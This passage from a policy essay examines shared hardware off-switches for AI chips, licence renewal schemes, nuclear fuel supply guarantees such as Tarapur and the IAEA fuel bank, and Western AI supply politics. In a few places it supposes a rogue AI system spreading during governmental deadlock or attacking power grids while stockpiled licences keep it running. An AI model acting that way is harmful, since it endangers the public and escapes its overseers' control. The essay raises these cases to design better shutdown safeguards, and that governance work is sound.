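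The paper suggests that the best way to keep the spirit of the idea is to use the chips only to verify what their owners do, without forced updates. Owners could still bind their own chips to a rule for a fixed period, perhaps only if a rival did the same. For a dependent state, this would be much safer than a shared off-switch, because foreign governments would gain no new power to stop its chips. They would have to respond to violations in other ways.

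### What happens when no signature arrives

A chip that "fails open" keeps running when it receives no instructions, while one that "fails closed" stops, for example when its licence runs out. This choice reverses the effect of requiring many signatures. If a shutdown command needs all five governments, any one of them can block it, but if a licence to keep running needs all five, any one of them can stop the chips by refusing to sign. The Thor missiles worked like the licence, since either side could prevent a launch. Aarne and Petrie therefore suggest that a licence from any one of several major states could be enough, so that the chips would stop only if all of those states refused. A government could easily agree to "unanimous approval" without noticing whether the approval was needed to stop the chips or to keep them running.

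Technical faults could also cause a licence to lapse. If each of five governments missed 2 per cent of renewals because of such faults, a licence that needed all five signatures would lapse at 9.6 per cent of renewals, but one that needed any three would lapse at fewer than one in 10,000.

As a compromise, the chip could fall back on a "baseline ruleset", a short list of permitted uses that no government can withdraw. It might let small clusters run anything and larger ones run models that inspectors had already approved. A hospital in Jakarta could then keep using its AI system while training of new models stopped. Like the backup computers in the second section, the ruleset would let a state tolerate a greater risk of coercion. But engineers couldn't reliably repair a flaw in the permanent rules, and inspectors might approve a model and later discover that it was dangerous.

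### Factories, emergencies and withdrawal

Joint control is of little use if one country can tamper with the chips in the factory. Aarne and Petrie propose stationing representatives of each major bloc there and having somebody other than the manufacturer test every guarantee processor. No country can yet make the most advanced chips entirely by itself, so the main powers might have to cooperate anyway. These measures could work, but Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with built-in guarantees would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older ones in the most advanced AI work. If a manufacturer started in January 2027, the new chips would take over between late 2030 and late 2034. Replacing the network cards in existing servers would be faster, but an attacker might be able to separate the cards from the chips more easily.

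Deadlock is a more serious problem for safety. In the worked example, a five-of-five rule would block two-thirds of justified shutdowns, and governments might argue for days while a rogue system spread. Petrie and Aarne would set different thresholds for different decisions. For instance, two of five governments might be able to order a 48-hour pause, but extending it would take four. If the governments decided independently, 99.3 per cent of justified pauses would pass, and so would 8.1 per cent of abusive ones. The victims of an abusive pause would lose two days of computing instead of a year, provided that the same two governments couldn't order another pause the following week.

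States can also leave a treaty. A country with its own chip factories could go back to making chips without guarantees, though it would need time to accumulate them and others could respond. Aarne and Petrie use a simple model of two rival blocs to ask when leaving would pay. If staying is worth 1, neither bloc gains by leaving first as long as

r(1 − c)p < 1

Here r is the value of winning an AI race, c is the chance that the race ends in a catastrophe for both, and p is the chance that the first to leave the agreement would win. If r is 1.5 and c is 0.1, the agreement holds as long as p is below 74 per cent. If r is 2, the limit falls to 56 per cent. This limit depends heavily on how much governments want to win, which is hard to measure and may change with an election.

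Aarne and Petrie think that agreements based only on verification would often be more stable than enforced rules. If one side cheated, the other could respond at once, because its own chips would have no locks. Under enforced rules, a state that found a way around the lock could advance quickly while its rivals' chips were still restricted. If it also had a veto, it could refuse to sign any change that would lift those restrictions.

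The model covers only the two strongest players. Indonesia has no advanced chip factory, so if it left the treaty, it would still have sealed chips that followed other countries' rules. It would also depend on the other members staying in the treaty. If one of five governments left and stopped signing, a licence that needed all five signatures would lapse everywhere, but one that needed only three would remain valid.

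### Who could hold the keys now

On 23 November 2026, UN secretary-general António Guterres called for countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported. A UN body could register chips, supervise factories and hold one of the keys. It would be weak as the only keyholder because it would depend on its members for money and access. Nuclear inspectors, for example, have been shut out of Iran's bombed sites. The UN body would need less power of its own if it were one of five keyholders.

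The countries that have come forward so far can't build the system by themselves. Six governments, including those of France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. According to The Next Web, the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The six governments could keep signing keys, but their signatures would have no effect unless manufacturers programmed the chips to check for them. Most of the leading chip designers are American and have to obey American law.

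Aarne and Petrie mention that large multinational companies might negotiate their own votes. But giving keys to OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft would add little independence, because the US government could give orders to all three. China is very unlikely to put a shared lock in its own chips without a veto. A worldwide scheme would therefore need both the US and China, and neither has signed even the Paris Call, which asks only for measures such as outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents.

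A smaller scheme might include only a seller, a buyer and a third country. The United States, Indonesia and Singapore could each hold a key to the chips in Jakarta, with two signatures needed for a shutdown. Singapore would decide if Washington wanted to stop the chips over a tariff and Indonesia refused, or if the data centre was running a dangerous system and Indonesia wouldn't act. Both sides would have to trust Singapore, which now needs American licences for advanced chips and might not want to offend Washington.

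The United States would also need a reason to give up sole control. It accepted a British veto over the Thor missiles when it urgently wanted bases within range of the Soviet Union. Indonesia has less to offer, but countries that bought their chips together might obtain a key that none of them could get alone.

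## Guarantees of supply

A holder can also leave the switch as it is and promise not to use it against customers who keep the agreed rules. This is an assurance, as defined in the second section, and it needs no new hardware. Governments have tried such promises for decades with nuclear fuel, where a supplier can idle a power station by withholding a shipment.

### Fuel for Tarapur

Tarapur, on the coast north of Mumbai, has two small reactors that the American company General Electric built in the 1960s. They run on enriched uranium, and India could not then make enough of it. In October 1963 the United States agreed to supply the uranium until 1993. According to Singh's newspaper column *Fact file of US nuclear policy in South Asia*, a contract signed in 1966 also required India to buy fuel only from the United States.

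India exploded a nuclear device in May 1974. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied, not from Tarapur's fuel. Congress nevertheless tightened the rules in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978. After a grace period of about two years, a country not recognised as a nuclear-weapon state could get American fuel only if it let international inspectors into all its nuclear plants. India admitted them to Tarapur, as it had promised, but refused to open the rest.

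President Carter had signed the act, but he tried to soften its effect on India. In June 1980 he approved two shipments that the American nuclear regulator had turned down. A Senate committee held hearings on how the new conditions applied to India, and the Senate let his decision stand by a margin of two votes. India's foreign minister, P. V. Narasimha Rao, later told parliament that only one of the two shipments had arrived.

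Rao's answers in Rajya Sabha's *Oral Answers to Questions* (1982) show that a sound legal argument did little to secure supply. He maintained that a 1978 American law could not change a 1963 agreement. The Americans answered that Congress would not let them deliver. India could have declared the agreement over, but Rao wanted to keep its advantages until 1993. Washington also had reason to preserve it because the inspections at Tarapur depended on it.

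In July 1982 the Americans therefore proposed that France supply the fuel on the 1963 terms. France then asked for some safeguards to continue after 1993, a condition India had already refused when the Americans asked for it. Piloo Mody, a member of parliament, thought it "somewhat childish" to keep insisting on an agreement the other side would not carry out, and wanted India to make its own fuel. Another member, Jaswant Singh, noted that India had been waiting six to eight years for French fuel for a different reactor. Rao could not say how long Tarapur's stock would last.

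The parties settled, and French fuel arrived in May 1983. France stopped supplying fuel when the original term ended in 1993, and China and then Russia took its place. *Nuclear treaty benefits start to flow*, a blog post by the consultancy Amritt, reports that by the spring of 2010 the two reactors were running on French and Russian fuel at 90 and 99 per cent of capacity.

That recovery followed a new agreement with Washington. Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India* dates the enabling law to December 2006 and the agreed text to July 2007. This time, as well as promising deliveries, the United States undertook to support an Indian fuel reserve and, if supplies failed, to convene friendly suppliers such as France and Russia. But President Bush told Congress in 2008 that these commitments were political and not legally binding.

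Tarapur is strong evidence that a written guarantee can fail a customer who keeps to its terms. It is weaker evidence that such a failure must be disastrous, since the reactors kept running and the original supplier helped to find a replacement. India was already seeking self-reliance before the episode. The World Nuclear Association's *India, China & NPT* describes a strategy of complete independence in nuclear fuel, and India had outlined the plan behind it in 1954, well before it signed the Tarapur agreement.

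### The fuel bank in Kazakhstan

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) keeps a reserve of low-enriched uranium for countries that lose their supplier. The agency owns the uranium and stores all 90 tonnes at a metallurgical plant in Oskemen, in eastern Kazakhstan. The IAEA says this could make enough fuel to power a large city for three years. According to NucNet, donors including the United States, the European Union and the United Arab Emirates gave $150 million, enough to run the reserve for an estimated 20 years.

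A member state can draw on the bank if it meets five conditions, which the IAEA publishes:

- exceptional circumstances have interrupted the supply of fuel to a nuclear power plant;
- the state can't get fuel on the market, from another government or by any other means;
- the agency's latest report on the state found that it had not diverted any declared nuclear material;
- the agency's board is not considering any problem with inspections there;
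- the state has a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which covers all its nuclear material.

The state must pay the full cost of restocking the bank. It can use the uranium only as fuel for power reactors, and needs the agency's consent to enrich it further, reprocess it or pass it on. The agency's director general decides whether a request meets the conditions. The board approved those conditions in advance and doesn't have to vote on each request, so a government that has just cut off a customer can't simply veto the replacement. That government might still persuade the board to open an inquiry into the customer, which would have much the same effect.

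The bank opened in December 2019. The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel* quotes a spokeswoman for the plant's operator on the stock, and the company said nobody had yet requested any of it. The simpler explanation is that several countries sell enriched uranium and a customer who loses one supplier can usually find another, though the reserve could also be deterring cut-offs. The bank also excludes the customers most likely to need it. It could not have helped Tarapur, for example, because India has no comprehensive safeguards agreement.

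Kazakhstan's location creates a further dependence. The country is landlocked, and NucNet reports that the agency had to negotiate a transit agreement with Russia before it could move uranium in and out. It later also arranged a route through China. These arrangements might reassure a customer in trouble with Washington but would not reassure one in trouble with Moscow.

An AI version of the bank could hold spare chip licences or a sealed copy of a model. Unlike the bank's uranium, which is as useful now as when it arrived in 2019, a model stored that year would be nearly worthless today. The stored model would need replacing every few months, and only the developer could supply the new one. But using a model doesn't consume it, so a single copy could serve every hospital in Indonesia for as long as the country had chips to run it.

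### Europe's request for a guarantee

The European Union has asked for a promise of supply that is not backed by any bank. Its chance to ask came with Pax Silica, the alliance on AI supply chains that Washington launched in December 2025. Leicht's *Forging a Pax Silica* describes a bargain in which allies get a share in American software and AI infrastructure in exchange for what they can offer in chipmaking, minerals and advanced manufacturing. Europe has much to offer because the Dutch company ASML dominates the market for the machines that make advanced chips.

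France was the most vocal sceptic and portrayed the alliance as an attempt to colonise Europe, according to The Next Web's *The EU signs up to Pax Silica*. Reiners reports that France dropped its opposition after informal guarantees that members would not have to copy American export controls, such as those on ASML's machines. Roberto Viola, the European Commission's most senior digital official, then signed in Washington without getting even an informal promise of access to chips and models in return.

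Agence Europe's *EU Member States set to authorise Commission* reports that the Commission joined Pax Silica on the understanding that a joint statement with the United States from the previous August guaranteed access to advanced semiconductors. In that statement, the EU planned to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips, but the United States undertook only to try to ease exports once Europe had security requirements that matched its own. European buyers could not enforce that undertaking in court. Pax Silica offers no firmer guarantee, since EU governments had authorised only a non-binding instrument.

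Since then Washington has offered allies faster trade rather than guaranteed supply. In August 2026 the State Department launched a programme to speed up trade in AI-related goods with allies, according to PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026). In November it wanted to turn Pax Silica into a wider pact on economic security. Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) reports that EU countries objected to vague definitions and feared losing some freedom to regulate.

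### Trusted partners

The June 2026 order against Anthropic's models led to a second attempt at a supply guarantee, this time for models. At the opening dinner of the G7 summit, national representatives discussed access for "trusted partners", mainly with Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary. Diplomats quoted in Arab News' *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models* (2026) said the partners could be countries or companies. A listed country could decide which of its hospitals and banks got access, whereas Washington would make that choice if it listed companies instead.

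European leaders appealed to shared interests. Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut* (2026) quotes Henna Virkkunen of the European Commission calling Europe "an economic opportunity, not a security risk". Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission president, pointed out that the European and American financial systems were connected, so a European bank that couldn't find its own software flaws was a problem for America too. The summit ended with a pledge of closer coordination and a study of the risks to financial stability, but iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* describes the partner scheme as still under discussion.

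Partners did get some access in the following weeks. Anthropic and the administration continued a programme that was to give Mythos to 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries. But the Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access when it saw fit, according to Ya Libnan's *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). Stanciuc's *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (2026) found that Washington was deciding which NATO members could use the models best suited to cyber defence. A trusted partner therefore has permission to use the models, but no claim if that permission ends.

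### Helberg's case against sovereignty

Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state who designed Pax Silica, thinks countries should stop trying to protect themselves by building their own AI. In *The Digital Sovereignty Trap*, he imagines forty governments that each pay for a national cloud and a national model. Each copies last year's breakthrough for a market too small to support it, while American companies invent the next one. He wants countries to share the best technology available among allies and build their own expertise on top of it.

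Helberg is probably right about the expense. Few countries could develop a leading model, and Indonesia would get more from adapting a foreign one. In the second section's inequality, this means that W, the value of the best substitute, will stay low however much a country spends. But a buyer with a low W has more need of protection against a cut-off, and he doesn't discuss cut-offs. His argument would be much more persuasive if the foreign model came with a guarantee of supply.

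His main example raises the same difficulty. When 5G phone networks arrived, he writes, the United States had no domestic maker of the core equipment and bought it from trusted allies. It also shut out Huawei, the Chinese market leader, to avoid depending on a supplier that answered to Beijing. Other governments are applying a similar test to American AI. The law firm Steptoe's *The EU's Upcoming Tech Sovereignty Regulations Could Further Disrupt US-EU Trade Negotiations* even lists 5G technology from Nokia, a Finnish company, among the things Europe could withhold in a dispute.

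### Bringing the supplier, or its code, to Europe

In a letter released on 28 June 2026, Austria's state secretary for digitalisation, Alexander Pröll, asked Virkkunen to explore the "strategic establishment and participation" of Anthropic within the EU. He offered legal certainty, capital and market access, but Reuters' *Austria urges Europe to host Anthropic following US curbs on AI access* notes that he did not say how this could happen. The Next Web's *Austria asks the EU to consider giving Anthropic a home in Europe* (2026) lists a subsidiary, a stake in the company and local data storage as possible meanings. DW reported that Matthias Mieves, a German Social Democrat, had made a similar proposal during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon.

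None of these versions would do much against an American order. A subsidiary's parent would still have to obey American law, and a shareholder can't issue an export licence. Storing customers' data in Vienna wouldn't keep a model running. Washington could probably stop the whole company from leaving, because sending a model's weights abroad is much more clearly an export than answering a foreigner's question. The Decoder's *EU seeks AI independence as Austria proposes luring Anthropic to Europe* calls the idea unrealistic, partly because the Trump administration would probably retaliate. If the move did succeed, European authorities would hold the off-switch, which would reassure customers in Europe but not necessarily those elsewhere.

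In April 2025, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, promised European customers that the company would go to court if any government ordered it to suspend cloud operations in Europe. According to CSIS's *The Transatlantic Tech Clash*, Microsoft would also keep a backup in Switzerland and give Europeans access to the data and code they needed. The company said it would write the commitment into its contracts with European governments.

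Microsoft's promise to sue offers limited protection, because a company normally has to obey an order while the court considers it. The June order ended before any court had ruled. The Swiss backup protects Europeans better, since they could use it even if Microsoft lost in court. But they would need their own engineers and servers to run it, and without updates the code would become outdated, as an F-35's mission data does.

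Microsoft's wording also doesn't cover sanctions against individuals. It covers only an order to stop operating in Europe, which Smith considered unlikely. The sanctioned prosecutor of the International Criminal Court lost his Microsoft email within weeks of the announcement. A government that wanted to put pressure on Europe would be more likely to pick individual targets than to order a shutdown of the continent, because individual sanctions would cost American companies far less.

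### What binds the holder

These remedies differ mainly in what happens if the holder changes its mind. The table runs from the weakest constraint to the strongest.

| Remedy | What restrains the holder | Would it survive a change of government? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement | Its reputation | Only if the new government agrees | EU–US joint statement |
| Contract with a company | A court, unless the law forbids delivery | Yes, but not a new law or order | Microsoft's commitments |
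| Treaty or similar agreement | International law and the other side's obligations | Often, but a legislature can override it | Tarapur |
| Stock held locally | Nothing, but a cut-off takes longer to hurt | Yes, until the stock runs out or ages | India's fuel reserve |
| Means of retaliation | The cost of a response | Yes, if the dependent state is willing to use it | ASML's machines |

A treaty is a weaker guarantee than its formality suggests. The Tarapur agreement lasted through the Kennedy, Johnson, Nixon and Ford administrations, then failed because of Congress. In American courts a later statute overrides an earlier treaty, although the United States still violates international law by breaking the treaty. The United States kept negotiating over Tarapur because it wanted to preserve the inspections. A treaty on AI chips would hold better if it also required the buyer to provide something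 the United States wanted to keep receiving, such as reports from the buyer's data centres.

Retaliation ranks highest because it acts directly on the holder of the off-switch and doesn't run out, but it deters only if the holder thinks it is likely enough. Suppose Washington would gain 20 by threatening to cut Europe off, and would lose 100 if Europe responded by stopping shipments of ASML's machines. If Washington put the chance of that response at 30 per cent, the expected loss of 30 would deter it. At 10 per cent, the expected loss would be only 10 and it would go ahead. The EU's legal tool for such cases, the Anti-Coercion Instrument, is untested. Using it requires the support of a large majority of member governments, and several of them depend on American troops, so Washington could reasonably put the chance at 10 per cent.

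Most countries have no company like ASML to give them leverage, so their best protection is probably a local stock of licences, with a contract or treaty that requires the supplier to replace licences as they expire. Indonesia, for example, could insist on six spare 30-day licences for every chip before it paid for the data centre. If the supplier then stopped issuing licences, Indonesia would have about half a year to negotiate, whoever was US president.

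### The cost to safety

A rogue AI system in the data centre could use the same six months, which is why Petrie wanted regulators to prevent such stockpiles. A guarantee that reassures buyers makes every cut-off harder, including a justified one. This conflict is worst for the remedies near the bottom of the table. If a model began attacking power grids, Washington could go back on a statement within the hour, but a local stock would let the attack continue.

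Penalties for breaking a guarantee make the holder of an off-switch wait for stronger evidence before using it. Suppose a suspect model would do damage worth 100 if the danger were real, and shutting it down would cost the holder 10 in lost sales. The holder should act once it thinks the chance that the danger is real exceeds 10 per cent. If it must also pay a penalty of 40, it will wait until the chance exceeds 50 per cent. Early evidence about a new kind of danger seldom supports an estimate that high.

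An exception for emergencies is the obvious answer, but it is hard to draft. If the holder decides what counts as an emergency, the guarantee is little better than a non-binding statement. An independent panel could help by judging the evidence afterwards and cancelling the penalty if the danger had been real. If the panel always judged correctly, the holder in the example would act once the probability of danger reached about 36 per cent. A safety regulator would prefer a lower threshold, though a wrongful shutdown would still cost the holder the full 40.

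A better arrangement for chips could be modelled on the fuel bank. The holder of the off-switch would sign spare licences in advance and deposit them with a neutral body rather than with the buyer. If the holder stopped renewing the regular licences, the chips would stop, and the neutral body would inspect the data centre. It would release the spares if the buyer had kept the rules. The holder could not block the release, because it would already have signed the licences. The guarantee would not delay a justified shutdown, but it would limit an abusive one to the length of the inspection. Hospitals would need some protection during that time, such as a few chips with their own spare licences.

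Holders also need measures milder than a shutdown, and a guarantee could allow these more freely. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) called for such measures after the June order, and the AI Kill Switch Act would allow some of them. The guarantee could then reserve its heaviest penalty for cutting off a whole country.

However carefully it is drafted, a supply guarantee cannot settle in advance which rules a customer will have to keep. India observed the rules it had accepted for Tarapur, but after India's 1974 nuclear test Congress decided that those rules were too weak. Washington had a serious reason to change them, though doing so gave India a serious grievance. Knowledge of AI's dangers is changing much faster than knowledge of nuclear weapons did in the 1970s, so a thirty-year promise on fixed terms would be reckless. A guarantee of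 two or three years would reassure customers less but make it easier to correct mistakes. If the rules changed during that term, existing customers would be free to finish it under the old ones, except in an emergency.
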